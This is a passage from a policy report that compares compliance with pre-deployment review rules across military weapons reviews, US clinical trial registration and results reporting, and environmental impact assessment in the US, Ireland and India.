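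Buchan classes all three as means of warfare because they feed directly into targeting and so affect what the armed forces can attack. He would exclude navigation software and programs that map terrain. His test would require a review of a targeting tool even if an officer makes every final decision, unlike the tests that New York employers and US civilian agencies apply to their own software.

Governments don't all use his test. Britain requires its lawyers to review software that processes target data. US policy requires reviews of weapons and weapon systems, but the US Army counts a component as part of a weapon system only if it has a "direct injuring or damaging effect". A program that ranks targets arguably has no such effect, so two allies could buy the same program and only one would have to review it. American commanders can still ask their legal advisers about the program when they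 plan an operation. The campaign group Article 36 has warned that narrow and inconsistent interpretations could let unacceptable technologies into service.

Software also makes it harder to decide when a weapon is new. Buchan would require another review after a material change. Modifying a program that defends a military's own networks so that it pursues attackers into theirs would count, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Australia's defence department goes further and plans to keep reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their working lives.

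Buchan's examples are easy because the engineers know what they have changed. But if a contractor retrains a drone's target-recognition model on new pictures, the drone may start classifying some civilian lorries as military ones, even though its description, speed and purpose stay the same. Somebody has to notice this before anyone can call the change material, and the people best placed to notice are those who made the update and want to deliver it. If the system keeps learning in the field, there may be no separate update, and so no obvious time to consult a lawyer.

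AI makes a review harder to carry out, even when everyone agrees that one is due. A system may distinguish soldiers from civilians very reliably in tests, but Buchan warns that the result could be luck if nobody can explain how the system does it. The system may also have learned from poor data, and an enemy can try to deceive it, for example by altering a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. Lawyers who can't get satisfactory answers from the engineers may have to restrict the system to defence, stable surroundings or direct human control, and reject it if those limits would not work. A commander's legal adviser in the field would seldom have the technical help to make that judgement.

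### What could stay secret

Governments have good reasons to keep much of a review confidential. It may contain details of a weapon's performance, a manufacturer's trade secrets or information that an ally supplied in confidence. It may also list the circumstances in which forces must not use the weapon, and an enemy could exploit that list.

The Dutch experience suggests that these reasons justify less secrecy than most governments maintain. In 2019 the Dutch commission proposed going back through all its earlier opinions, and in 2020 it advised the minister to publish almost all of them, with sensitive passages removed where necessary. The government has since put the opinions online. J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, the commission's secretary, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Transparency and the Experience of the Netherlands* (2024) that arms makers and armies already reveal a good deal about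 their weapons through press releases, public tenders and visible deployments. A review also concerns the weapon in general, not its use in a particular operation. Boddens Hosang concludes that the benefits of transparency "far outweigh any concerns". Governments that develop secret weapons of their own would have more to hide and might not be able to publish as much.

States that keep their reviews secret could still publish their procedures, as Britain has done and as the ICRC urges all states to do. Publishing them poses little security risk and gives other governments a model to copy, though it doesn't show whether anyone follows the procedures.

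States can also compare methods in private. Britain brought 14 states together to do this in 2015, and Australia has since convened meetings in Sydney and Geneva. The most recent meeting, in March 2025, began with officials presenting their national practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Most participating states are probably already interested in reviewing weapons, so the meetings are more likely to improve reviews than to get states to start them.

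Attitudes among the others may be changing. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, states that wanted a ban at first distrusted legal reviews, partly because their loudest advocates opposed any new treaty. By 2023 the whole group had agreed on what such reviews should consider. Liivoja thinks the talks may have encouraged some governments to re-examine their own procedures, but cautions that the timing doesn't prove it.

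Governments could also confirm that a review took place, giving its date and the office responsible, while keeping the legal opinion secret. Norway already requires something similar in its internal files. If a purchase is already public, an enemy would learn very little from the confirmation, and outsiders could begin to calculate how often reviews are done. The confirmation would not show whether the lawyers had done the review well, and it could not cover weapons whose existence is secret.

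## What a third party can refuse: clinical trial registration and results reporting

Clinical trials are much easier to count than weapons reviews, because US law puts them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. The National Library of Medicine runs the site, which records when each trial began, when it ended and when its sponsor (the company, university or hospital responsible for it) filed the required information. The sponsor has to register the trial at about the time the first patient enrols and report the results within a year of completion. Sponsors register nearly nine in ten trials on time but report results on time for only about four in ten.

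Only registration resembles a pre-deployment review, since it is due near the start of the trial. Results reporting is due after the trial, when the patients have already taken the drug, but it is a useful comparison because the same sponsors must submit both to the same database, under threat of the same fines. One large difference is that leading medical journals refuse to publish trials that were not registered in time, whereas a sponsor that fails to report its results faces few such refusals.

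### What the 2007 statute and the 2017 rule require

Congress created the duties to register trials and report their results in Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA). A rule that took effect on January 18, 2017 specified the requirements in more detail and extended results reporting to trials of products that the FDA had not approved.

The duties apply to "applicable clinical trials". These are, broadly, studies with a link to the United States in which researchers give participants an FDA-regulated drug, biological product or device. Phase 1 trials (small, early tests of a drug), feasibility studies of devices and studies that only observe patients are exempt. The FDA (2024) noted in its answer to a petition that most studies in the database appear to fall outside the results requirement.

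A sponsor must register within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry describes the treatment, who can take part and which outcomes the researchers will measure. Summary results are due one year after the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. A sponsor can get more time in some circumstances, for instance if it is applying for approval of the product. The sponsor must also confirm once a year that its entry is accurate, and upload the trial's protocol and statistical analysis plan along with the results.

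The database contains enough information about each trial for an outsider to guess fairly well whether the law applies, so null compliance is less of a problem here than with hiring software. It is still a problem, though. The FDA maintains that no software can reliably identify the covered trials, and its staff check confidential documents by hand before accusing anyone.

### A rule that journals made

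In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, announced that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. Sponsors of trials that began enrolling after July 1, 2005 had to register them before the first patient joined. Sponsors of trials already under way had until September 13, 2005 to register them.

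A 1997 statute already required some American sponsors to register trials of treatments for serious diseases, but it carried no penalty. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of registered trials rose 73%, from 13,153 in May to 22,714 in October.

Part of that jump was a backlog of older trials, whose sponsors rushed to meet the September deadline. Companies also had other reasons to be more open, such as the 2004 lawsuit in which New York's attorney general accused GlaxoSmithKline of concealing unfavourable trials of an antidepressant in children. A simple before-and-after count can't separate the lawsuit's effect from that of the journals, but the increase came around the journals' deadlines, about a year after the lawsuit, so the journals probably caused most of it.

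The editors had no legal power over sponsors, but they could refuse to publish trials that sponsors wanted published. They also required registration when a trial began, before its sponsor knew how it would turn out. A company that skips registration may find two years later that it has an excellent result that no leading journal will print. Most sponsors therefore want to keep the option of publishing, including those whose trials will later disappoint them. Once the results are in, a sponsor with a failed drug may have no interest in submitting a paper, so editors can't use the threat of refusal to make it report them.

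This blocking step sometimes fails. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 published trials from three medical specialties and found no registration for 89 of them. Authors can take an unregistered trial to a less strict journal, and a sponsor can register on time and then change the listed outcomes.

DeVito and Goldacre's *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007* is the fullest measurement of compliance with the legal duties. They downloaded the whole database on January 18, 2021, four years after the rule took effect, and identified 27,645 trials the rule covered. Each requirement applied to a different subset of these trials.

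| Requirement | Trials it applied to | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the protocol and statistical plan with the results | 5,449 | 99.1% |
| Register within 21 days of the first enrolment | 27,645 | 88.4% |
| Verify the entry in the past year | 16,709 | 75.6% |
| Ask for a reporting delay before the deadline | 1,354 | 66.0% |
| Report results within a year | 8,863 | 39.5% |

Sponsors registered the remaining 11.6% of trials late, by a median of 111 days. A quarter of these registrations came almost a year late or more, by which time a short trial may have finished. The journals' rule is stricter than the statute, so some of the 88.4% of trials that met the legal deadline would fail it. For example, a sponsor that registers ten days after the first patient enrols complies with the law, but a journal could still reject its paper.

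The 99.1% at the top of the table covers only trials with fully posted results. Of the 3,414 trials that were due to report but had not fully posted results, 107 had at least one of the documents. Across all 8,863 trials due to report, the figure would be about 62%.

The denominator for the 88.4% on-time registration rate is also incomplete, because the database doesn't include trials that sponsors never registered. The rate across all trials must be somewhat lower.

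Companies registered 91.9% of their trials on time, compared with about 86% for universities, hospitals and other sponsors. More experienced sponsors also did better. DeVito and Goldacre sorted the trials into four groups by how many the sponsor had registered. Sponsors with at most 11 trials registered 86.1% on time, compared with 93.1% for those with 988 or more.

### How many sponsors report their results

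Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, used an algorithm to find 13,327 trials that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and were very likely to fall under the statute. Sponsors had reported results for 13.4% of them within a year of the trial's end. Some of the missing reports were lawful, because before the 2017 rule sponsors of unapproved products could wait longer to report.

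*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers the first trials whose results were due under the new rule. Sponsors reported results on time for 40.9% of the 4,209 trials. The later study by DeVito and Goldacre included about twice as many due trials and found almost the same rate.

In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to be covered and past their deadline had no results information in the database. The agency counted a trial as missing only if the sponsor had submitted nothing, so this figure is not comparable to the roughly 60% of trials that missed the deadline in the earlier studies, and it does not show that violations have halved. The comparable figures are in the last column below.

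| Study | Due trials | Reported within a year | Reported at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| DeVito and Goldacre | 8,863 | 39.5% | 68.8% |
| FDA | Not given | Not given | 70.4% |

On this evidence, reporting improved considerably after the 2017 rule and has hardly changed since 2021. The last row is the least reliable because the agency did not disclose which years it had examined or the split between drug and device trials, as King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out.

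Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, blamed companies for "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Lawyers who advise sponsors disagree. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, accept that a few sponsors may hide bad news, but in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about whose job it is to report, and some sponsors have gone out of business. Two other lawyers told Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that researchers often think about the journal article and don't know they must also report results to the database.

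These lawyers have an obvious interest in the innocent explanation, but the data mostly support it. Sponsors with at most 11 registered trials reported 19.4% of their due results on time, while the most experienced sponsors reported 66.5%. Companies, which have share prices to protect, reported 45.2% on time, against about 35% for other sponsors. If concealment were the main cause, we would expect universities to do at least as well as drug companies. *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, which Tidmarsh wrote as head of the FDA's drug centre, attributes the difference to the regulatory departments that large companies have and many academic centres lack. A small company with a single drug and a failed trial still has strong reason to withhold its results, and these averages can't show how often that happens.

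### Fines that nobody has paid

The FDA can fine a sponsor for failing to register a trial or report its results. Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) describes the procedure. The agency first sends a preliminary notice and reviews the case again after 30 days. If the information is still missing, it publishes a formal Notice of Noncompliance, and the sponsor has 30 more days to comply. After that, the agency may seek up to $10,000 for all the violations in the case, plus $10,000 for each further day the violations continue. A sponsor that failed to comply for another year could in principle owe more than $3.6 million.

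For years the FDA hardly used even the first step, the pre-notice. Through a freedom of information request, Reshma Ramachandran of the Yale School of Medicine and colleagues obtained 58 pre-notices sent between 2013 and April 2021 (Craven, 2021, *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*). One concerned a missing registration. The FDA had sent a batch in 2013 and 2014, then few or none until 2020, and had sent none to federal agencies that sponsor trials themselves. Wicks and Clissold count 232 pre-notices and eight formal notices by April 2026.

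In February 2023 Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a non-profit that campaigns for access to medicines, filed the *Citizen Petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines North America*. UAEM asked the agency for more warnings, at least 250 pre-notices a year, a public list of pre-notices, and fines where appropriate.

The FDA replied a year later. It agreed to publish the pre-notices, and had already put the existing ones online in December 2023. It refused to commit to a number, because each case needs a manual check and the same staff have other work that may matter more to public health. It also refused the request for fines, citing a Supreme Court decision that generally leaves enforcement to an agency's "absolute discretion". It explained that to impose a fine, it would have to assemble evidence and witnesses for a hearing before an administrative judge,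 and that the sponsor could then appeal to a departmental board and a federal court.

The statute requires the FDA to issue a formal notice once it determines that a sponsor has violated the law. But the agency decides when to make that determination, so it can lawfully leave a case open for a long time.

The FDA also argued that its approach was working. Its inspectors had inspected sponsors more than 430 times since 2017 and found few violations of the registry rules. This record is hard to reconcile with the 29.6% the agency later announced, unless the sponsors it inspects are unusually careful. They may well be, since a company that expects an inspection has a reason to get its records in order.

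The agency made a broader effort at the end of March 2026, when it wrote to the sponsors of over 3,000 trials, some 2,200 companies and researchers in all. The messages asked for voluntary compliance and came before any pre-notice. Some recipients may have done nothing wrong, because the list included trials whose submitted results had not yet cleared the library's quality checks.

It is hard to tell what the messages achieved, because the FDA does not seem to have published a count of the trials that reported afterwards. Makary had left the agency by June, when Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) described him as a former commissioner. In October the agency issued a transparency roadmap. Studna's *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (2026) lists its five areas, which include rejection letters, labelling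 and inspection records but not results reporting to ClinicalTrials.gov. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that the agency also sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

No sponsor appears to have paid a fine in the more than eighteen years since Congress authorised them. In July 2026, the table of formal notices on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight cases and no penalties. Nothing since then suggests that FDA has imposed one.

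Investors may be a more credible threat to some companies. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, warns of securities fraud claims against companies that praised their drug pipelines while withholding bad results. In August 2026 the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission signed an agreement to share confidential information, which could make such cases easier to bring. The agreement would put little pressure on universities, which have no shareholders.

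### Letters, trackers and named sponsors

Although the fines have gone unused, individual letters seem to work well. Ramachandran's team studied 57 pre-notices about missing trial information and found a median of 22 days between letter and submission. Acceleron Pharma finished a trial in June 2017 and ignored a pre-notice in July 2020. In April 2021 it became the first sponsor to receive a formal notice, and it filed its report of the negative study within a day, according to *Another drug firm faces potential fines*, from the news service of RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

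The FDA chose these cases and may have picked sponsors it expected to respond. Still, if a sponsor can finish the work in three weeks, the size of the task probably did not hold it back.

Others have tried to apply pressure without legal powers. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs a public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA wasn't publicly tracking compliance. The tracker lists overdue trials by name, ranks sponsors and adds up the fines the US government could have imposed.

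UAEM used the tracker's data to choose 39 sponsors with many overdue trials and urged them to improve. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026). Several institutions improved notably, while others did not change or got worse. UAEM reported no comparison group, and sponsors with a large backlog tend to file some overdue results in any four-month period, so the campaign's effect could be smaller than 2.17%, or zero. However, four months is a short time for a university hospital to change how it handles its paperwork.

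In the European Union, regulators' reminders seem to have achieved far more. Sponsors had reported results for 49.5% of due trials in early 2018, when the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began emailing them about overdue results. The share later reached 83.6%, even though the regulators could not fine sponsors at the time, according to CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back*.

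The emails may not explain all of the improvement. Researchers also launched a public tracker of European sponsors in 2018, according to Citeline's *Pharma ‘Doing The Right Thing By Patients,’ Major Trial Transparency Study Finds*. National regulators also began prompting sponsors at some point. RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public* reports that six were doing so and that four others appeared to be doing little or nothing. The European figure includes late reports, so it is comparable to the American 70%, not the 40%.

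A new EU law with a one-year deadline for reporting results came into force in 2022, and early compliance was again poor. Of the first 234 drug trials due to report under it, 116 had reported on time, 20 had reported late, and 98 had published no substantive results, according to Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, a post for the campaign group TranspariMED. Twenty health groups complained to the EMA in June 2026. The agency replied on July 2 in *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) and announced a set of measures that month.

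By November the EMA was publishing a quarterly reporting rate and sending sponsors automatic reminders before, on and after their deadlines. It was also telling national regulators which trials were overdue, which at least one regulator had been unable to work out itself. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, reports that by the agency's measure, under 10% of due trials now lack results.

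The 42% and under-10% figures measure different things, so they don't establish that the rate fell that far within months. The academic study checked whether the results were substantive, while regulators do not appear to check the contents of the documents sponsors upload. The EMA also knows which sponsors have lawful extensions, information that outsiders generally lack. That may be why a new independent dashboard from Poland shows a different compliance rate from the EMA's.

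### Is registering simply cheaper?

The gap between 88.4% and 39.5% may be due to the blocking step, but it may also exist because registering is much easier than reporting. Fines can't explain it, since the same fines apply to both duties and the FDA has collected none for either. A sponsor can copy most of a registration from its existing protocol. Reporting requires someone to prepare tables of participants, outcomes and side effects and get them through the library's quality checks, often after the research team has moved on. If sponsors are doing the easy task and putting off the hard one, the journals may have little to do with the gap.

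In DeVito and Goldacre's table, sponsors complied less often with other easy duties than with registration, which suggests that ease alone does not secure compliance. Confirming once a year that an entry is accurate should usually take less work than writing it, yet compliance was 75.6%, well below the rate for registration. Requesting a reporting delay is also a small task, and it benefits the sponsor, but a third of the sponsors who asked did so after the deadline. Among the least experienced sponsors, timely registration was 86.1% and annual verification only 61.6%.

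Trials that were never registered can explain some of this gap, but not most of it. The true rate of timely registration would fall to 75.6% if about 4,700 covered trials had never been registered, which is conceivable. It would fall to 39.5%, the rate for results reporting, only if about 34,000 had never been registered, which is more than all the covered trials in the database.

The events of 2005 are better evidence for the journals' influence because registering a trial remained about as easy as before. That summer, the journals began threatening to refuse papers on unregistered trials, and registrations rose by 73%. The 1997 statute had required registration of many such trials for years without a similar rise.

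In Europe, governments run a blocking step: a sponsor must apply through the EU's registry for permission to start a drug trial, so it has to supply the trial's details before it can enrol anyone. STAT's *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results* reports that the registry had more than 99% of the expected registration data for the 234 trials due to report results, but had on-time results for fewer than half of them. Cost and the blocking step could explain this difference equally well, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

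Neither explanation easily accounts for the success of reminders. A letter doesn't reduce the work of reporting, and the early European emails didn't block anything, but sponsors who received them often reported. Many had apparently forgotten, or each person involved had assumed that a colleague would do it. That would also explain why compliance with annual verification is poor, since it comes due on a date when nothing else is happening. It also suggests that a blocking step works partly as a reminder. A researcher who plans to publish hears about registration from colleagues, ethics committees and journals' instructions to authors while the whole team is preparing the trial.

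Cost probably still matters for the sponsors with the fewest resources. The least and most experienced sponsors differed by 7 percentage points in timely registration and by 47 in timely reporting. A small hospital can fill in a registration form about as well as a large drug company can, but it may have nobody who knows how to prepare the results tables. Reporting isn't prohibitively expensive for companies that have such staff. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news item, describes research on the further studies that the FDA asks for when it approves a drug. Companies published the vast majority of the results from the completed studies, though some appeared outside ClinicalTrials.gov and the count was not limited to results that met a one-year deadline.

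The blocking step very likely explains part of the gap, and the ease of registering explains another part, but we can't tell from the available data how much each explains. The cleanest test would be to deny something to sponsors that don't report results, while leaving the work of reporting unchanged. American law already makes such a test possible. A company that applies to sell a drug must certify to the FDA that it has met the registry requirements, although it can often lawfully delay reporting results until the agency has decided. The statute also provides for withholding federal grant money from sponsors that don't comply, and the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of health research, promised in 2022 to use that power more. Bruckner's group reports that a French ministry has cut funding to researchers who fail to register and report their trials. If those researchers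 start to report at close to the rate at which sponsors register, the work of reporting was not the main obstacle.

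## What courts can stop and governments forgive: environmental impact assessment

An environmental impact assessment is a study of what a dam, mine, road or factory would do to its surroundings, and the law usually requires one before a public authority lets the builder start. If the assessment is missing, neighbours and campaign groups can often ask a court to stop the project, whereas nobody can make the FDA pursue a sponsor that fails to report its trial results. The threat of a court case is much weaker if the government approves projects that builders have already finished.

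### From screening to decision

Procedures differ between countries, but most follow the same order. For a wind farm on a peat bog, officials would first decide whether the project could do enough harm to need an assessment. This step, called screening, is the coverage decision, and officials often make it from a list of project types and sizes. In scoping, they decide which effects the study must examine, which might include noise, effects on birds and the risk that excavation will cause a peat landslide. The developer's consultants then usually write the study, which also looks at alternatives such as a different site. During consultation, the authority publishes the study and invites comments from residents and other public bodies. Finally, it decides whether to permit the wind farm and on what conditions.

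A mistake early in this sequence is hard to repair later. If nobody lists the peat during scoping, even a long, careful study can miss the landslide risk. Starting construction early does similar harm, because a turbine that costs almost nothing to move on a map is expensive to move once it is set in concrete.

Who can challenge an omission also varies. In the United States, people whom a project would concretely harm can sue the federal agency that approved it. In the European Union, residents and environmental groups can go to their national courts, and the European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice. Indian campaigners can petition a special environmental tribunal or the higher courts. They all have an advantage over New York's job applicants, who can't see the software that scores them. A building site is hard to hide, so its neighbours can ask to see the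 assessment.

### How US courts made agencies do the reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969, requires federal agencies to prepare a "detailed statement" before they take major actions that would significantly affect the environment. These actions can include issuing a permit or providing a grant or loan, so NEPA also affects many private projects. The 1969 text set no fine and did not mention lawsuits.

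The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power stations, at first treated the duty as paperwork. Its staff prepared environmental statements, but its licensing boards did not have to consider them unless someone at the hearing raised an environmental objection. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland sued. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court held that these rules made "a mockery of the Act". It ruled that agencies had to weigh environmental effects at every important stage, whether or not anyone objected, and that courts could overturn decisions made without doing so. The commission had to rewrite its rules and reconsider plants already under construction.

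Plaintiffs have since used the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on challenging government decisions, to ask courts to cancel approvals that lack a proper review. An inadequate or missing review can therefore block a project. A company can't safely borrow against a permit that a judge may cancel, so it has a reason to want the agency to do the review, even if both would rather skip it. But the courts enforce only the procedure, and an agency that has studied the damage may approve the project anyway.

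Lawsuits are rare compared with reviews. NEPA covers more than 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). *Are New Developments Actually Speeding Federal Permit Reviews*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, puts the number of suits at about 100 to 150, or roughly one for every thousand actions. The risk is much higher for large projects. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, sorted the appeals court rulings of 2025 by the type of review in dispute and found that 14 of 31 concerned full environmental impact statements, which make up under 1% of all reviews.

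GAO (2014), Congress's audit office, found that agencies do not routinely count their smaller reviews, so nobody can calculate what share of the reviews NEPA requires are done. But in 29 of the 31 rulings, the agency had written an assessment or a statement, and the dispute was over whether it was good enough or of the right kind. Opponents of a pipeline would hardly overlook a missing study, so outright omissions on big federal projects are probably uncommon.

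### Most actions get the lightest review

American agencies sort their actions into three levels of review. An environmental impact statement is the full study, which agencies must normally finish within two years. An environmental assessment is a shorter study, with a one-year limit, that agencies often use to decide whether the full study is necessary. A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions, such as routine maintenance, that the agency has found do not normally have significant effects.

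*NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) has the best recent data on how often agencies use each level. The paper, written for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, analyses a government collection of documents. The table compares its figures for energy projects with the older government-wide estimate that GAO reported.

| Actions | Number of reviews | Exclusions | Assessments and full statements |
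|---|---|---|---|
| All federal actions (estimate) | Not counted | About 95% | Under 5% assessments, under 1% statements |
| Energy-related actions in the collection | 31,508 | 91% | 9% |
| Department of Energy | 19,370 | 96% | 4% |
| Bureau of Land Management | 11,375 | 87% | 13% |

The Department of Energy and the Bureau of Land Management supplied about 98% of the energy reviews, so the 91% figure applies mainly to those two agencies. The collection has large gaps for other agencies, including the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service.

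The law allows exclusions and most excluded actions are small, so an exclusion is not a skipped review. Zapatka and Landau found that solar projects with more generating capacity were more likely to receive a fuller study. But the agency that wants to take an action also decides whether it fits an excluded class. Some agencies require a written explanation for that decision and others require only internal approval, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. When an agency publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether an exclusion was justified, which is another case of null compliance. Zapatka and Landau recommend that every agency publish its exclusions.

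Many projects never reach this screening. About 95% of American solar capacity is on private land, and most of those projects need no federal decision that would trigger NEPA.

### What the Supreme Court and Congress changed

In May 2025 the Supreme Court made NEPA suits much harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a railway to carry oil out of Utah. The federal board that approved it had prepared a full environmental impact statement but not examined in detail the extra drilling and refining the line might encourage. The Court ruled unanimously for the board. It held that agencies need not analyse the effects of separate projects and that judges must give them wide discretion over what a study covers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains.

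Agencies have won almost every appeal decided since the ruling. Danko (2026), a conference presentation, counts 13 such appeals in 2025, of which agencies won 12 outright and one in part. They also won every 2026 appeal decided by the time of the talk. NAEP's figures for the whole of 2025 show 23 outright wins in 31 cases. If those 31 include Danko's 13, agencies won outright only 11 of the 18 decided earlier in the year. These numbers are small, but plaintiffs also think their chances have worsened. Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Reassess NEPA Strategy After String Of Court Losses* (2025) quotes one environmentalist as saying "we're more cautious about the litigation we're bringing".

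The ruling weakens the pressure to do a thorough review more than the pressure to do one at all, because a judge can defer to an agency's choice of what to study only if the agency studied something. An agency that did no review might instead claim an exclusion, and agencies won both of the 2025 appeals about exclusions.

The rules that agencies follow have also changed. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, used to issue NEPA regulations for the whole government. In February 2025 a federal court held that the council had no authority to issue binding regulations, and the council then revoked all of them. The main permitting agencies issued new procedures that summer. In the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026), the council's chairman, Katherine Scarlett, said that NEPA's "regulatory reign of terror has ended".

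Congress has now gone further than the Court. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which cut the time a project's opponents have to sue from up to six years to 150 days. Only people who commented during the public comment period may sue, and a court that finds a review flawed can only send it back to the agency for correction, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

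The limit on what courts can order probably matters most. If a permit stays valid while the agency corrects its study, the company can keep building and may finish the pipeline before the second study is done. The company and its bank then have much less reason to care whether the first study was sound. Agencies often approve exclusions without any comment period, so the rule about commenters could matter for omitted reviews, depending largely on how courts apply it in such cases.

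Supporters of the law wanted to spare builders years of uncertainty, and 46 House Democrats voted for it. Their party's leaders opposed it, saying it "eliminates judicial review" (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026). That is an exaggeration, because a project's opponents can still sue and win a correction if they act quickly. But they can no longer use NEPA to have a judge halt construction, and the fear of a halt gave the 1971 ruling much of its force.

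### Derrybrien: a wind farm without a proper assessment

In 2003 builders started work on a 70-turbine wind farm, then Ireland's largest, on top of a mountain at Derrybrien in the west of the country. They cleared forest and dug out peat up to 5.5 metres deep. That October the peat gave way in a landslide two kilometres long, according to the European Commission's *Environmental impact assessment* announcement. Green News' *State fined €5 million over Derrybrien wind farm* reports that the landslide killed about 50,000 fish, blocked roads and affected the water supply of the town of Gort.

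A 1985 EU directive required governments to ensure that projects likely to have significant environmental effects were assessed before they received consent. The Commission took Ireland to the Court of Justice over a wind farm. Ireland argued that the version of the directive that applied to the project's first phases did not list wind farms. In July 2008 the court ruled that the directive did list peat extraction and road building, and the wind farm had needed both. The developer's environmental reports had not examined whether the soil was stable, and the court found that Ireland had failed to ensure a proper assessment.

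In the same ruling, the court condemned Ireland's practice of letting developers obtain permission afterwards on ordinary terms, because it might encourage them not to check whether they needed an assessment. Ireland responded in 2010 by creating "substitute consent", a retroactive approval for projects that had gone ahead without a required assessment. According to a minister's answer to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2021), the government and the Commission then discussed until the end of 2017 how to bring Derrybrien into compliance. Its turbines had been producing electricity since 2006.

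The Commission went back to court and proposed a penalty of €12,264 a day. In November 2019, more than 11 years after the first ruling, the court imposed €15,000 a day, more than the Commission had asked for, plus a lump sum of €5 million. Ireland argued that the time for challenging the original permits had run out, but the court held that an expired deadline does not make an unassessed project lawful (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019).

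The wind farm's owner, the state-controlled utility ESB, finally carried out an assessment and applied for substitute consent. The planning board refused on February 4, 2022, which ended the daily penalty (Irish Legal News, *Ireland no longer being fined €15,000 per day over wind farm*). ESB permanently shut the site down that March. By then the daily penalties had reached about €12 million, bringing the total fines to roughly €17 million.

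The Irish state paid all of that money. The court had no power to fine ESB in this case, and ClientEarth's *Court of Justice comes down hard on persistent failures* notes that a company in ESB's position may even claim compensation from the state. The government still took more than two years to resolve the case, although the fines gave it a strong reason to do so. The fines gave a private developer, who would not have to pay them, much less reason to ask for an assessment before digging.

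### India's changing rules on late clearance

Since 1994, India has required certain projects to obtain environmental clearance before work starts. A 2006 government notification replaced the original rules. The government and the Supreme Court have since changed their positions repeatedly on whether a builder that ignored the requirement can get clearance later.

| Date | Decision | Late clearance for a project that started without it |
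|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | The environment ministry opens a six-month window | Available to existing violators that pay compensation and repair damage |
| July 2021 | A ministry memorandum sets up a standing procedure | Available at any time |
| May 2025 | The Supreme Court strikes down both measures | Barred |
| November 2025 | The court recalls that judgment by two votes to one | Unsettled until a new hearing |
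| July 2026 | The court upholds the 2017 window and quashes the 2021 memorandum | Closed to new applicants; clearances already granted stand |

The judges who banned late clearance in May 2025 called it "alien to environmental jurisprudence". The majority that recalled their judgment thought the judgment conflicted with earlier rulings. Ujjal Bhuyan, one of the judges behind the ban, was on the new bench and dissented, arguing that late clearance contradicts the foundations of environmental law, according to Outlook India's *Supreme Court Recalls Verdict Barring Post-Facto Green Clearances In 2-1 Decision*.

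In July 2026 three judges took a position between the two. Prior clearance remains the rule, and a project without it risks closure and, where necessary, demolition. But the government may create a narrow, time-limited exception by formal notification if an overriding public interest justifies it. The 2017 window qualified because it covered only projects already in violation when it opened. The 2021 procedure failed because builders could use it repeatedly, which the judgment called "a perpetual amnesty scheme" (quoted in Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III*). The court also kept its power to grant late clearance in exceptional cases, according to SCC Online's *Can an Office Memorandum Create a Perpetual Ex Post Facto Environmental Clearance*.

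Critics object to the court's reasoning as well as the result. The court said it had to balance every living being's right to a clean environment against an "aspirational right to development". Down To Earth's *A weak legal foundation* calls that starting point legally incorrect.

### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

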